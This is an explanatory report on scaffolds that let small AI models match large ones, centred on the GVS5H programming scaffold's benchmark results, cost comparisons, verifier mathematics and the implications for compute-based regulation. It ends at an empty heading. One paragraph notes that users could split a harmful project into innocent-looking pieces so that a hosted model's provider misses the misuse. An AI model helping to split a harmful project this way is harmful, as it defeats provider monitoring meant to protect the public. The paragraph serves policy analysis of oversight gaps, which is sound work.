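# Scaffolding that lets small AI models match large ones, and what it means for capability thresholds

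## Model size, training compute and scaffolds

A scaffold is the software that surrounds an AI model while it works on a task. It consists of prompts, code, tools and repeated calls to the model, and it turns a single answer into a process of drafting, checking and revising. It does not change the trained model. With a good scaffold, a small, cheap model sometimes scores as well as a model many times its size that answers in a single attempt.

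Several laws classify AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, on the assumption that this amount roughly tracks what a model can do. A scaffold adds to what a model can do after training, without changing the amount of computation used to train it.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. Model size normally means the number of parameters. Training adjusts the parameters repeatedly until the model predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Some developers release models with open weights, which means anyone can download, run and modify the parameters and build any scaffold around the model.

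Many recent models have two sizes: their total parameters and their active parameters, which are the ones used on a given token. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, while a mixture-of-experts model consists of many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so only a fraction of its parameters are active. In *GVS5H*, Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) tested a programming scaffold on both dense and mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 125 billion total parameters and 6 billion active. Kimi-K3, from Moonshot AI, has about 2.8 trillion total parameters and sends each token through roughly 16 of its 896 sub-networks.

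Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. A rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains the factor of six. Passing one token forward through the model takes two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training must also work backward through the network to determine how to adjust each parameter, which triples the total to six. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives an example. Training a language model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

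These numbers are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10²⁴ is two orders of magnitude larger than 10²². *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of training data, applies the formula to a range of open-weight models, counting active parameters for mixture-of-experts models.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
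| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 1 billion | 9 trillion | 5.4 × 10²² |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

Training compute is not always proportional to model size. Trinity Large has fifty times the parameters of Qwen3-8B, yet its training took less compute. Qwen3-1.7B has less than twice the parameters of the small Llama model but took about seven times the compute, because Alibaba trained it on far more text.

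Inference compute is what it costs to run a trained model. There is no backward pass, so the factor falls from six to two, which *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) uses as the standard rule of thumb:

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Gao and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B, a dense open-weight model, 100 hard programming problems with one call for each. It produced 7.42 million tokens, so the whole set took about 2 × 27 billion × 7.42 million, or 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Inside their scaffold the same model produced 18.6 million tokens, for about 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is still more than a million times less than the training compute of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. (Both rules leave out attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. It was typically under 10% of the total for models of the GPT-3 era, but its share grows with the length of the text.)

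For a single user with a hard problem, even a wasteful scaffold uses very little compute compared with training a bigger model. But *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that when a service has hundreds of millions of users, inference can use more compute in total than the training run.

### Why regulators count training compute

Researchers have found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, falls in a regular way as developers spend more training compute on more parameters and data. These relationships are called scaling laws. Ability at real tasks usually improves as loss falls, but less smoothly. For instance, early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until training compute passed about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when scores jumped. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, larger training runs drove most of the past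 decade's advances, while gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra compute when the model is used.

Compute appeals to regulators largely for practical reasons. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that it is a single number that is easy to calculate, and that companies providing the chips can verify it without seeing how the model works. Developers plan their parameters and data in advance, so they can estimate the figure before training starts. The Commission asks only that an estimate fall within a 30% margin of error, and it also accepts a calculation from the number of chips, their speed, their utilisation and the hours they ran. Training also costs more as compute increases. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, at 2024 rental prices,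 so a high threshold spares small firms and universities.

They recommend using compute only as a first filter, and testing the model itself to decide which safeguards it needs. Their reason is that compute predicts loss, loss predicts capability, and capability predicts risk, but each only loosely.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model.

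### What a scaffold contains

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) defines a scaffold, or harness, as a procedure that calls a model repeatedly without changing it, keeps information between calls and uses earlier answers to choose later questions. This definition covers many designs, which mostly combine a few parts.

The simplest part of a scaffold is repeated sampling, which runs the model on the same question many times and selects one of the answers, perhaps the most common. Checking adds a verifier, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model, that accepts or rejects the model's output. In debate, several copies of a model answer, read one another's answers and revise their own. Tools let the model run code or search the web. Memory, often just a folder of notes, carries results from one call to the next.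 A scaffold can also divide the work into roles, with one call planning and others carrying out the steps.

Gao and colleagues' programming scaffold uses three of these. A manager call writes a plan and assigns tasks one at a time, worker calls carry them out and update shared notes, and ordinary software runs the candidate program against the problem's public tests when possible. Every manager and worker call uses the same model in a fresh conversation.

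Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves with one attempt at each. Qwen3.8-27B scored 66.8% as a bare model and 92.4% inside the scaffold. The difference of 25.6 percentage points is the scaffolding gain. Some researchers convert it into a compute-equivalent gain, the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. The bare model's attempt was a single call, whereas an attempt inside the scaffold is a run of up to ten rounds, of which only the final program counts.

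Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, compare the weights to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. They argue that a better scaffold extends what a model can do, up to some limit set by the weights, and that an auditor who checks only whether the weights have changed will miss a rewritten scaffold. They describe an experiment that would test their argument by keeping the model fixed and varying only the scaffold, but they have not yet run it.

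### Four other ways to improve a small model

Scaffolding is easy to confuse with fine-tuning, training a model to reason at length, distillation, and general progress in training efficiency. Unlike scaffolding, all four change how a model is trained, and their effects are stored in its weights.

Gai and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics to compare scaffolding with fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. Their scaffold arranged calls to the model in a tree, where the lowest calls proposed solutions independently and higher ones combined them. With 85 calls, it reached 43.6% accuracy. They then fine-tuned the same model on transcripts of the scaffold's runs to imitate the whole procedure in a single pass, and its accuracy levelled off near 36%. A 4-billion-parameter model given the same fine-tuning closed the gap.

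The scaffold was therefore supplying something that a model of that size could not simply learn as a habit, and Gai and colleagues give a proof of why this can happen. In their proof, the task is to decide whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links. If a scaffold runs the search and keeps the list of points already visited, the model only has to tell whether one point links directly to another. Without the scaffold, a model of fixed depth that must decide in one pass, or after a short chain of reasoning steps, cannot do this for every network, assuming the widely believed conjecture that the complexity class NL is not contained in the class TC⁰. The result concerns worst cases and does not predict how large the gap will be on any practical task.

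One way around the obstacle is a longer chain of reasoning. Developers now train models to write out intermediate steps before answering, all within a single call. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), 50 steps of training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 19.5% to 64.4%, while its answers grew from 3,922 tokens to 18,728. Like a scaffold, this approach uses more inference compute, here nearly five times as much per answer, but it also adds to training compute. In reinforcement learning, which rewards good practice answers, the model has to generate those answers first. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) puts the total at about ten operations per parameter for each practice token, instead of the usual six.

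Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes two phases. The student first learns from answers the teacher wrote. It then writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each token closer to the teacher's. Alibaba built its small Qwen3 models by distillation from larger ones. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-1.7B scores 36.9 on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, compared with 9.0 for Qwen2.5-1.5B from the previous generation. The two models differ in other ways too, so distillation probably explains only part of the gap. The Commission's guidelines treat distillation rather generously, because a developer should count the compute that generated any non-public training data but may leave out the compute that trained the teacher.

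A strong model can also help a weak one without any training. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had strong models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, OpenAI's smaller model, on four tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs and goals. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91. Much of the gain came from moving work out of the model and into ordinary code, so it is debatable how much the small model's own performance improved.

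The training compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models on a single capability scale, which makes it possible to estimate how much less compute a later model needs to reach the same level. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), estimates of the yearly reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold. At the low end, a given capability takes a tenth of the training compute after about two years, and at the high end after about seven months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the efficiency progress between 2017 and 2023 may come from two innovations whose benefit grows with scale, which suggests that small models gained less from it than large ones.

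On the model card for Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen reports a score of 42.2 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 13.3 for Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier model of the same size. Both ran in the same scaffold, so the scaffold cannot explain the difference. More training compute might explain it, but the card does not say how much was used for either model. Better training also accounts for some of the result when a new small model with a scaffold matches an old large model without one.

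### What counts as small

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper from the research organisation RAND, counts models as small if they have fewer than 30 billion parameters. Such models increasingly run on cheap hardware, partly because of quantization, which stores each parameter with less precision. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 reduces the memory needed to store 30 billion parameters from 60 gigabytes to 15, which a good laptop can hold. Qwen3.8-27B is just under the 30 billion limit and has about a hundredth as many parameters as Kimi-K3.

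The line is a poor guide to ability, because ability at a given size keeps rising. Puri looked at more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for an average score of 35% on a set of six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.6-27B beats Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a flagship of the previous generation with 397 billion parameters, on all the major coding benchmarks. Mixture-of-experts models are also harder to classify, because their memory and compute needs can correspond to very different sizes. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next needs the memory of a 125-billion-parameter model but uses less compute per token than a dense model with 8 billion parameters. Closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 variants and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 have undisclosed sizes, so calling one "small" is at best a guess based on its name and price.

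## What it means for a small model to match a large one

In August 2026, Gao and colleagues at Persis Capital published a programming scaffold called GVS5H, short for "Gorilla vs. 5 Humans". They write in the title of their code repository that five Qwen3.8-27B models "Match Claude Fable 5", a far more expensive model from Anthropic. The scaffold actually calls one model repeatedly, on average six or seven times per problem. "Match" can mean several things, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

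### How the GVS5H scaffold works

Because every call starts afresh, information passes between calls only through a shared folder, which holds the problem statement, a plan, notes and the current program. The loop runs as follows:

1. A manager call reads the problem and writes a strategy of three to six sentences, along with three to six starting tasks.
2. A worker call brainstorms. It writes no program, but identifies the main difficulty, lists approaches and pitfalls, and adds them to the notes.
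3. A manager call merges the plan and the brainstorm into one task list. It then either marks the problem as finished or picks the next task.
4. A new worker call carries out that task, rewrites the program and the notes, and suggests what remains to do.
5. The verifier runs the program on the problem's public tests. These are the sample inputs and outputs that contestants can see. The manager receives the result and the first failing case, and a failure overrides any decision to stop.
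6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat up to ten times. If the loop ends without the manager's approval, a last worker call writes the final program.

A few safeguards keep the loop from getting stuck. The loop stops if the manager assigns the same task twice in a row. If a worker reaches the limit of 128,000 output tokens, a short extra call summarises its unfinished reasoning so that its ideas are not lost. The plan and notes also have length limits.

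On one contest problem, for example, the bare Qwen3.8-27B found the right approach, which was to treat the problem as finding a minimum cut in a network. It then checked special cases until it ran out of tokens, and never wrote a program. Inside the scaffold, the model put the same idea into the plan, and a worker turned it into a working program. The model solved the problem on all five tries with the scaffold and on none without it.

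### The results

LiveCodeBench is a collection of problems from programming contests. Gao and colleagues used the 100 most recent problems in its hard category, which a model is less likely to have seen during training. They ran each model on the whole set five times and graded its programs with hidden tests. The bare model got the same solving instructions and token limit as the workers, but only one call. The costs below are for one pass through all 100 problems at list prices.

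| Model | Bare model | With scaffold | Cost, bare | Cost, with scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.4% | not run | $61.11 | not run |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.2% | 93.0% | $2.73 | $5.76 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8% | 92.4% | $18.95 | $47.82 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.4% | 92.0% | $3.46 | $15.43 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 80.8% | 88.0% | $3.41 | $11.71 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 70.4% | 81.2% | $0.41 | $1.50 |

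All five models that received the scaffold improved and lost little. With the scaffold, Qwen3.8-27B solved 134 of its 500 attempts that it had failed without it, and failed only 6 that it had solved. Qwen3.8-27B is the only model in the table known to fall under Puri's limit for small models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 552 billion parameters in total.

### How well the result holds up

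Scaffolded Qwen3.8-27B scored 2.0 points higher than Fable 5, but the difference is not statistically significant. With 95% confidence, the scaffolded model is at most 0.8 points worse than Fable 5 on problems like these. This is decent evidence that it is about as good as a single call to Fable 5, but not enough to show that it is better.

Which model scores higher also depends on a repair to the grading. LiveCodeBench's standard grader gave Fable 5 87.4% and the scaffolded Qwen model 84.4%, but Gao and colleagues found two defects in it. The first made the grader repeatedly return the first line of input to programs that read their input in a particular way, so correct programs failed. The Qwen model sometimes wrote such programs, but Fable 5 never did. The second made the grader accept only the stored answer to four problems that have more than one valid answer. Fixing both defects added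 8.0 points to the scaffolded Qwen model's score and 3.0 to Fable 5's, which put the Qwen model ahead. The repairs look sound because they apply the same rules to every model.

Part of the scaffolding gain comes from recovering answers that the token limit had cut off. The bare Qwen model reached the limit in 150 of 500 attempts, and 35 attempts produced no program. With the scaffold, it solved 28 of those 35, which accounts for 5.6 points of the 25.6-point gain. A higher limit would not have produced the same gain. When Gao and colleagues let the bare model write up to 250,000 tokens, its score rose only to 70.0%, and in eight attempts it became unstable and used all its tokens without writing a program. In one of these, it repeated the same phrase 7,743 times. Fable 5 reached the limit only three times in 500 attempts, so a scaffold has fewer failures of this kind to fix.

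The verifier could run public tests on 73 of the 100 problems. The tests for the other 27 were in a format it could not use. Contest problems are unusual in coming with tests, and the gain could be smaller on work where there is no reliable way to reject a wrong answer. The tests probably don't explain the whole gain, though. Gao and colleagues had tried an earlier version of the scaffold, with four rounds and no verifier, on a separate group of models. Claude Opus 5 and MiniMax-M3, an open-weight model with 428 billion parameters, each gained 7 points.

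Other models in that group gained nothing or got worse in some settings. Kimi-K3 scored 86% with or without the scaffold when reasoning was on, but the scaffold raised its score from 33% to 76% when reasoning was off. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an older Alibaba model, rose from 26% to 44% with reasoning on and fell from 35% to 27% with reasoning off. On one problem with reasoning off, its brainstorming call found the fast method that the bare model had used successfully, but rejected it as too error-prone and chose a slower one, which a worker then implemented with a bug. Each score comes from a single pass, so differences of four or five points can be noise. But the large swings suggest that the scaffold mostly supplies planning and discipline that a model lacks in a given setting, so a model that already plans well and stops in time has little to gain.

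*¿5 modelos de IA chicos le ganan a uno gigante programando?* (Blanco, 2026) describes the only outside replication so far, which was small. The developers of memdoor, a program for running coding agents, rebuilt the scaffold as a workflow in their own software and ran Qwen3.8-27B on the first 10 of the 100 problems, five times each. Their version solved an average of 9.8 of the 10, compared with 9.6 for the original scaffold and 8.0 for Fable 5 in a single call. Blanco calls the two scaffolds' results a tie. A French news report was less cautious, with the headline *Une équipe de 5 modèles Qwen3.8-27B bat Fable 5 sur LiveCodeBench Hard* ("bat" means "beats").

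The lead over Fable 5 looks bigger here than in the original experiment, but it could come from just two problems that Fable 5 always fails. Fable 5 solved 90% of the full set but only 80% of these ten, which happened to be harder for it. The replication is better evidence that the small model can reliably solve such problems in someone else's software than that it is better than Fable 5.

### Four senses of matching

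A claim that a scaffolded small model matches a large one could mean any of the following:

- **Against a bare large model:** the small model with a scaffold scores as well as the large model in a single call.
- **Against an equally scaffolded model:** the small model still keeps up when the large one gets the same scaffold.
- **At equal cost:** the small model scores as well for the same money or less.
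- **Across many tasks:** the small model keeps up on a broad range of work, including work for which nobody designed the scaffold.

GVS5H gives good evidence that a small model with scaffolding can match a large model without it on one kind of task. Gao and colleagues also considered mathematics and general knowledge tests, but dropped them because the models' scores were already close to perfect.

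#### Against an equally scaffolded model

Fable 5 was never run with the scaffold because that would have cost too much. The nearest substitute is Opus 5, which rose from 88% to 95% with the earlier version of the scaffold, even though that version had fewer rounds and no verifier. This was the highest score in the study, but its 2.6-point lead over scaffolded Qwen3.8-27B is within the noise of a single pass, so the two models may be equally good on these problems. Opus 5's improvement shows that a strong model can still gain from this kind of scaffold, so Fable 5 would probably gain something too.

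*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), a test from the project that maintains the Ruby on Rails web framework, compares 17 models in the same scaffold. Each model had three attempts at each of 21 programming tasks, and hidden checks tested the results. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 76% of its attempts, Fable 5 in 90% and its successor Fable 5.1 in 92%. The sample is small, so the 14-point gap between Qwen3.8-27B and Fable 5 amounts to only nine attempts out of 63, and Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task worded like a security report. Still, the small model is clearly behind the large ones when they all use the same scaffold.

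Two models given the same scaffold can use different amounts of computation. Scaffolded Qwen3.8-27B wrote about fifteen times as many tokens per pass as Fable 5 did in single calls. Gao and colleagues did not test whether Qwen3.8-27B would do as well if it spent those tokens in a simpler way. That comparison matters even more for debate and voting.

#### At equal cost

Scaffolded Qwen3.8-27B cost 22% less than Fable 5 at the published prices. Gao and colleagues used a market price of $2.55 per million output tokens, and they note that the saving disappears at 1.28 times their assumed prices, which some hosting companies charge. In the memdoor replication, the median run cost $0.39, but some runs cost far more, which raised the average to $0.72 ($35.79 for all 50 runs). Fable 5 had averaged $0.61 per problem on the full set. The problems differ, so the two averages are only roughly comparable,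 but they are not evidence of a reliable saving.

The large model's price can also fall. Kryukov and Petrov paid $146 for Fable 5's 63 attempts and $75 for Fable 5.1's, a day after the newer model came out. If the same saving applied to LiveCodeBench, a pass would cost about $31, well below the price of scaffolded Qwen3.8-27B.

Flash-Next is much stronger evidence. With the scaffold, it scored 93.0% for $5.76 a pass, about 9% of what Fable 5 cost, so prices could shift substantially without changing the conclusion. GPT-5.6-Luna with the scaffold also slightly outscored GPT-5.6-Terra, the more expensive model in the same family, without it, at less than half the cost.

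Price is only a rough guide to computation. It includes the seller's profit, and outsiders cannot work out how much inference compute Fable 5's answers took without knowing the model's size. List prices also leave out waiting time. The median run in the memdoor replication took 40 minutes, which is too slow for some purposes. For someone running an open-weight model on their own machine, time and hardware are the main constraints.

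#### Across many tasks

Geography is a useful check because it is far from contest programming. *MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) presents 46,060 questions about distances, borders, directions and other spatial relations between real places, with correct answers computed from geographic databases. On a standard subset of 4,979 English questions, Qwen3.8-27B alone got 18.5% right, less than the 28.8% available from always giving the most common answer to each type of question. It got 49.1% with the relevant facts in its prompt, and 65.3% when it could also write and run Python code. The latter was the best result of the nine models tested in full.

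They then compared Qwen3.8-27B with Fable 5.1 on 109 questions of mixed type and difficulty, again supplying the facts. Fable 5.1 answered 73.4% correctly and Qwen3.8-27B 52.9%, a gap of 20.5 points (95% interval 12.5 to 28.1). When Qwen3.8-27B could use its built-in reasoning mode and write more at each step, its score rose to 64.2% and the gap shrank to 9.2 points (95% interval 2.0 to 16.3). Fable 5.1's lead came from the harder questions.

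The two models had different scaffolds. Qwen3.8-27B had at most ten steps and a restricted version of Python. Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with no limit on steps and access to any software library. Neither could search the web. A more generous setup for the small model closed more than half of the original gap, and a scaffold as good as Fable 5.1's might have closed more. The sample is also small, and Fable 5.1 went through it only once. Even so, the small model matched Fable 5 on contest problems but trails Fable 5.1 on both these questions and the Rails tasks, so a match on one benchmark is weak evidence that there will be a match on another.

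### When the small model can call a large one

Some systems get good results from a small model by passing the difficult steps to a large one. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) describes one such experiment on a banking benchmark, in which one configuration sent difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar also adapted the instructions to each model, because the same prompt can lead different models to make different mistakes. The costs cover inference at three budget levels but exclude the developer's time. That omission matters more here than for GVS5H, which gives every model the same short, generic prompts. The method also requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones.

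Small models can be trained to recognize when to consult larger ones. *The Protege Pattern*, a guide to coding agents, describes how Kon and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to consult a frontier model. Together, the two models solved 42.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The previous record for a small model was 17.0%. NVIDIA's *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems* presents an 8-billion-parameter model that directs larger models and other tools. It outperformed GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, two large models from 2025, on three benchmarks at lower cost. Both small models received extra training, so these results don't come from scaffolding alone.

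Whether such a system counts as a match depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company that wants cheap, good answers can reasonably say yes, because it pays for the large model only when it needs it. But the result doesn't show that the small model can match the large one alone, because the ability belongs to the pair. A simple way to find the small model's share is to disconnect the large one and run the test again. By contrast, the scaffolds that Qian and colleagues had strong models write for GPT-5.4-mini still work with the strong models disconnected, because the small model could use them without further help.

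The distinction matters for safety. The provider of a hosted large model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, and any rule based on training compute already covers the model. A small open-weight model with a scaffold can run on a private computer, where nobody can do those things. However, a user could break a harmful project into pieces and send the large model only those that look innocent, and the provider might not notice. If the large model also has open weights, there is no provider, but the user could have run that model directly, so the small one mainly saves money.

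### Ranking and absolute level

A scaffold can raise a small model's performance, and it can change which of two models is better. These effects often occur together, but not always. In the GVS5H experiment, Qwen3.8-27B's performance and rank both rose, and it moved from last to second among the five models that received the scaffold. On the geography questions, the ability to run code raised its score by 16 points with the same facts available, but Fable 5.1 still scored higher.

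For rules about dangerous capabilities, a model's absolute level of capability matters most. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve 90% of a set of dangerous tasks. A model that scores 67% alone and 92% with a scaffold has crossed that threshold. If a larger model would score 95% with the same scaffold, that doesn't reduce the harm the smaller one could do. The objection that the large model was never given the scaffold is a good argument about the ranking, but it is not evidence that the small model is safe.

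The ranking does matter for some decisions. Evaluators can use it to decide which models to test first, and it matters in contests such as cybersecurity, where defenders may stay ahead of attackers if they have better models. Whether scaffolds change the ranking also affects how a compute threshold fails. If scaffolds improved every model by a similar amount, training compute would still put models in roughly the right order, but a threshold based on the performance of models without scaffolds would be too high. If scaffolds helped small models much more than large ones, the order would become unreliable, and moving the threshold would not fix it.

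GVS5H's scores are too near the maximum to show which of these is closer to the truth. Among the five models with both results, the gap between best and worst shrank from 21.6 points to 11.8. Some of that is real catching up, but a model that starts at 88% cannot gain 25 points with any scaffold. The gap might widen again on harder problems.

Results on individual problems are a better guide to absolute level than the averages are. The minimum-cut problem went from never solved to always solved, which is a real gain for a user of Qwen3.8-27B, although the bare model had already found the key idea and only failed to finish. Some of the geography questions remained unsolved with every scaffold. One type asks for a place's codes in two systems that divide the globe into cells, and none of the nine models in the main study got a single one right, even with all the facts and a working copy of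 Python. Böckling and colleagues traced part of the trouble with such cell codes to calls to functions that did not exist in the installed software. The models made such calls on 61% of these questions, mostly because they had learned an older version. Up-to-date documentation in the prompt might fix that, in which case the limit was partly in the scaffold rather than the model.

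## Verification loops: sampling many answers and checking them

No model in the geography study ever produced a correct pair of cell codes, so a better way of choosing among its answers would not have helped. Models solve many other problems on some attempts but not all. A verification loop works on these if the model produces a right answer and the verifier recognises it. Given enough attempts, small models produce a right answer to far more problems than they solve in a single attempt, but recognising the right answer is usually harder than producing it.

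### How often a right answer turns up

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of several attempts is right. Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts (p = 0.05) has about a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (k = 100), because the chance that every attempt fails is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

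The formula applies to a single problem. It gives the wrong result for a whole benchmark if p is the model's average score, because the average hides how much problems differ. A model that solves half of its problems 54% of the time and never solves the others averages 27%, but its coverage can never exceed 50%. Iyengar (2026) found a similar real case in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, averages 27% on problems from the MATH benchmark. If all the problems were equally hard, its coverage after ten attempts would be 96%. It is actually 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. A second model often fails on the same problems, which limits the benefit of mixing models. Mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B gained 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

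*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) is the classic study of coverage, the share of problems a model answers correctly at least once. It sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem and found that coverage kept rising smoothly as the number of samples grew by several orders of magnitude. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of contest programming problems on one attempt and 7.1% within 10,000. But none of the eight Pythia models, which had probably seen less code in training, solved any of them in 10,000 attempts. High coverage can also overstate a model's ability. The tiny Pythia-160M got at least one right answer on 57% of MATH problems in 10,000 attempts, but only the final answer counted, so some of these were probably lucky guesses.

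### What an imperfect verifier does

Suppose a verifier accepts right answers at rate s and wrong ones at rate f. Out of many attempts, a fraction ps are right and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Acceptance by the verifier multiplies an answer's odds of being right by s/f, where s is the share of right answers it accepts and f is the share of wrong ones. A fairly good verifier might accept every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, which makes s/f 20. That raises the odds from 1 to 19 to 20 to 19 (about 51%) for a model with p = 0.05, and from even to 20 to 1 (about 95%) for a model with p = 0.5.

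The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so more sampling cannot close the gap between the two models. It only makes it more likely that the verifier accepts something. Iyengar gives an exact expression for the success rate when the system submits a random accepted answer, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. For the weaker model it gives:

| Attempts | Coverage | Chance of submitting a right answer |
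|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 51% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 51% |

A stronger model that is right 55% of the time on a single attempt would beat the weaker one, however many answers the weaker one sampled. For the weaker model to reach 95%, the verifier could accept no more than about one in every 360 wrong answers.

If the checker never accepts a wrong answer (f = 0), rejecting right answers does less damage, because the system can try again. If f is above zero, accepting fewer of the right answers (a lower s) hurts too, because it lowers the ratio s/f.

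These formulas apply to independent attempts. When a loop returns the error message to the model, later attempts can be better, raising both p and the ceiling. The verifier's mistakes still limit the result.

### Exact verifiers

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, so f is essentially zero and coverage translates directly into solved problems. The hidden tests that grade a benchmark are also exact for scoring purposes, because they define the score.

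With verifiers like these, weak models can outperform strong ones. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct with many attempts beat a single attempt by GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model, at both Lean proofs and contest programming. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6%, compared with 24.0% for one attempt with GPT-4o, and cost less than a third as much.

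Sampling a small model can be a better use of inference compute than sampling a large one. When Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its 70-billion-parameter version the same number of operations, the smaller model had higher coverage on both sets of mathematics word problems and on the Lean problems. On contest programming, the larger model almost always did better.

In the programming results, Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed the tests that graded it. A programmer without such tests has to choose among the attempts in some other way, and will usually do worse. Brown and colleagues also tested mathematics word problems, which have no automatic verifier. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When majority voting or reward models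 (models trained to score answers) chose the answer, its score rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

### Partial tests

Most software has some tests, but they don't cover everything. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how much this matters on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of simple programming problems. It used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were really correct. In one problem, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

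Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. For several models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's score on a single attempt, so they could not match GPT-4o through sampling, however many attempts they made. Stroebl and colleagues also found that the best number of attempts was often ten or fewer. Models solve easy problems in the first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. When they assumed that releasing a wrong program does four times as much harm as releasing a correct one does good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they examined.

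More recently, Iyengar measured how often wrong programs pass the original HumanEval tests. The rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o, and it rose steadily with ability across 17 models. A fixed set of tests therefore filters out a weak model's mistakes better than a strong model's. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' findings, because stronger models write far fewer wrong programs. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, then with those two error rates, a passing program would be right 88% of the time for the weak model and 97% for the strong one. That gap is much smaller than in the example above, which used the same f for both models.

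Contest programming seems to be a favourable case for checking answers. Iyengar ran about 80,000 programs written by Llama and Gemma models against their problems' public tests and found that wrong programs rarely passed. This is encouraging for GVS5H, which uses such tests. But those models were older and much weaker than Qwen3.8-27B, whose wrong programs may pass more often.

### Models as verifiers

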